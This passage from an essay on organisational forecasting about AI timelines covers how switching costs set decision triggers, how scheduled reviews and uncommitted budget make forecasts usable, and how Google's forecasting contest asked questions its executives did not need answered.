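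Switching costs also affect where to set the trigger. An organisation on B with a switching cost of 1 should switch when the probability of early arrival passes 0.6. Starting from 0.4, it would need an observation at least 2.25 times as likely if AI is coming early as if it is coming late. If switching were free, 1.5 times would be enough. A trigger set without accounting for these costs will go off too easily, and staff may learn to explain it away.

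Scheduled reviews make considering forecasts part of an organisation's routine. Coefficient Giving's grant write-ups show that staff will record forecasts if the form has room for them, but don't show whether anyone uses them. Even a well-timed forecast can go unnoticed, as Japan's foresight exercises reportedly did. A review is more likely to affect decisions if some of the budget is uncommitted at the time. The foundation with three-year grants has a third of its budget come free each year, and could hold its review just before it gives that money to the same grantees again.

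The remaining remedy is to have decision-makers help write the questions. Google tried a version of this with its second market in 2022, when Schwarz met the leaders of the company's language model teams and designed a forecasting contest with them. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's management much more than it did people close to the technology. The contest had covered topics such as when Google would add language models to Gmail, but *The death and life of prediction markets at Google* concludes that executives would have wanted to know when Microsoft would add them to Outlook.

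The team leaders who had helped write the questions weren't the executives who had to respond to a competitor. A safety funder could make the same mistake by consulting its researchers about questions that its board will have to act on. It could guard against this by asking the person who controls the money what she would do if the forecast were 20% and if it were 80%. If she would make the same grants either way, the forecasters should look for another question.
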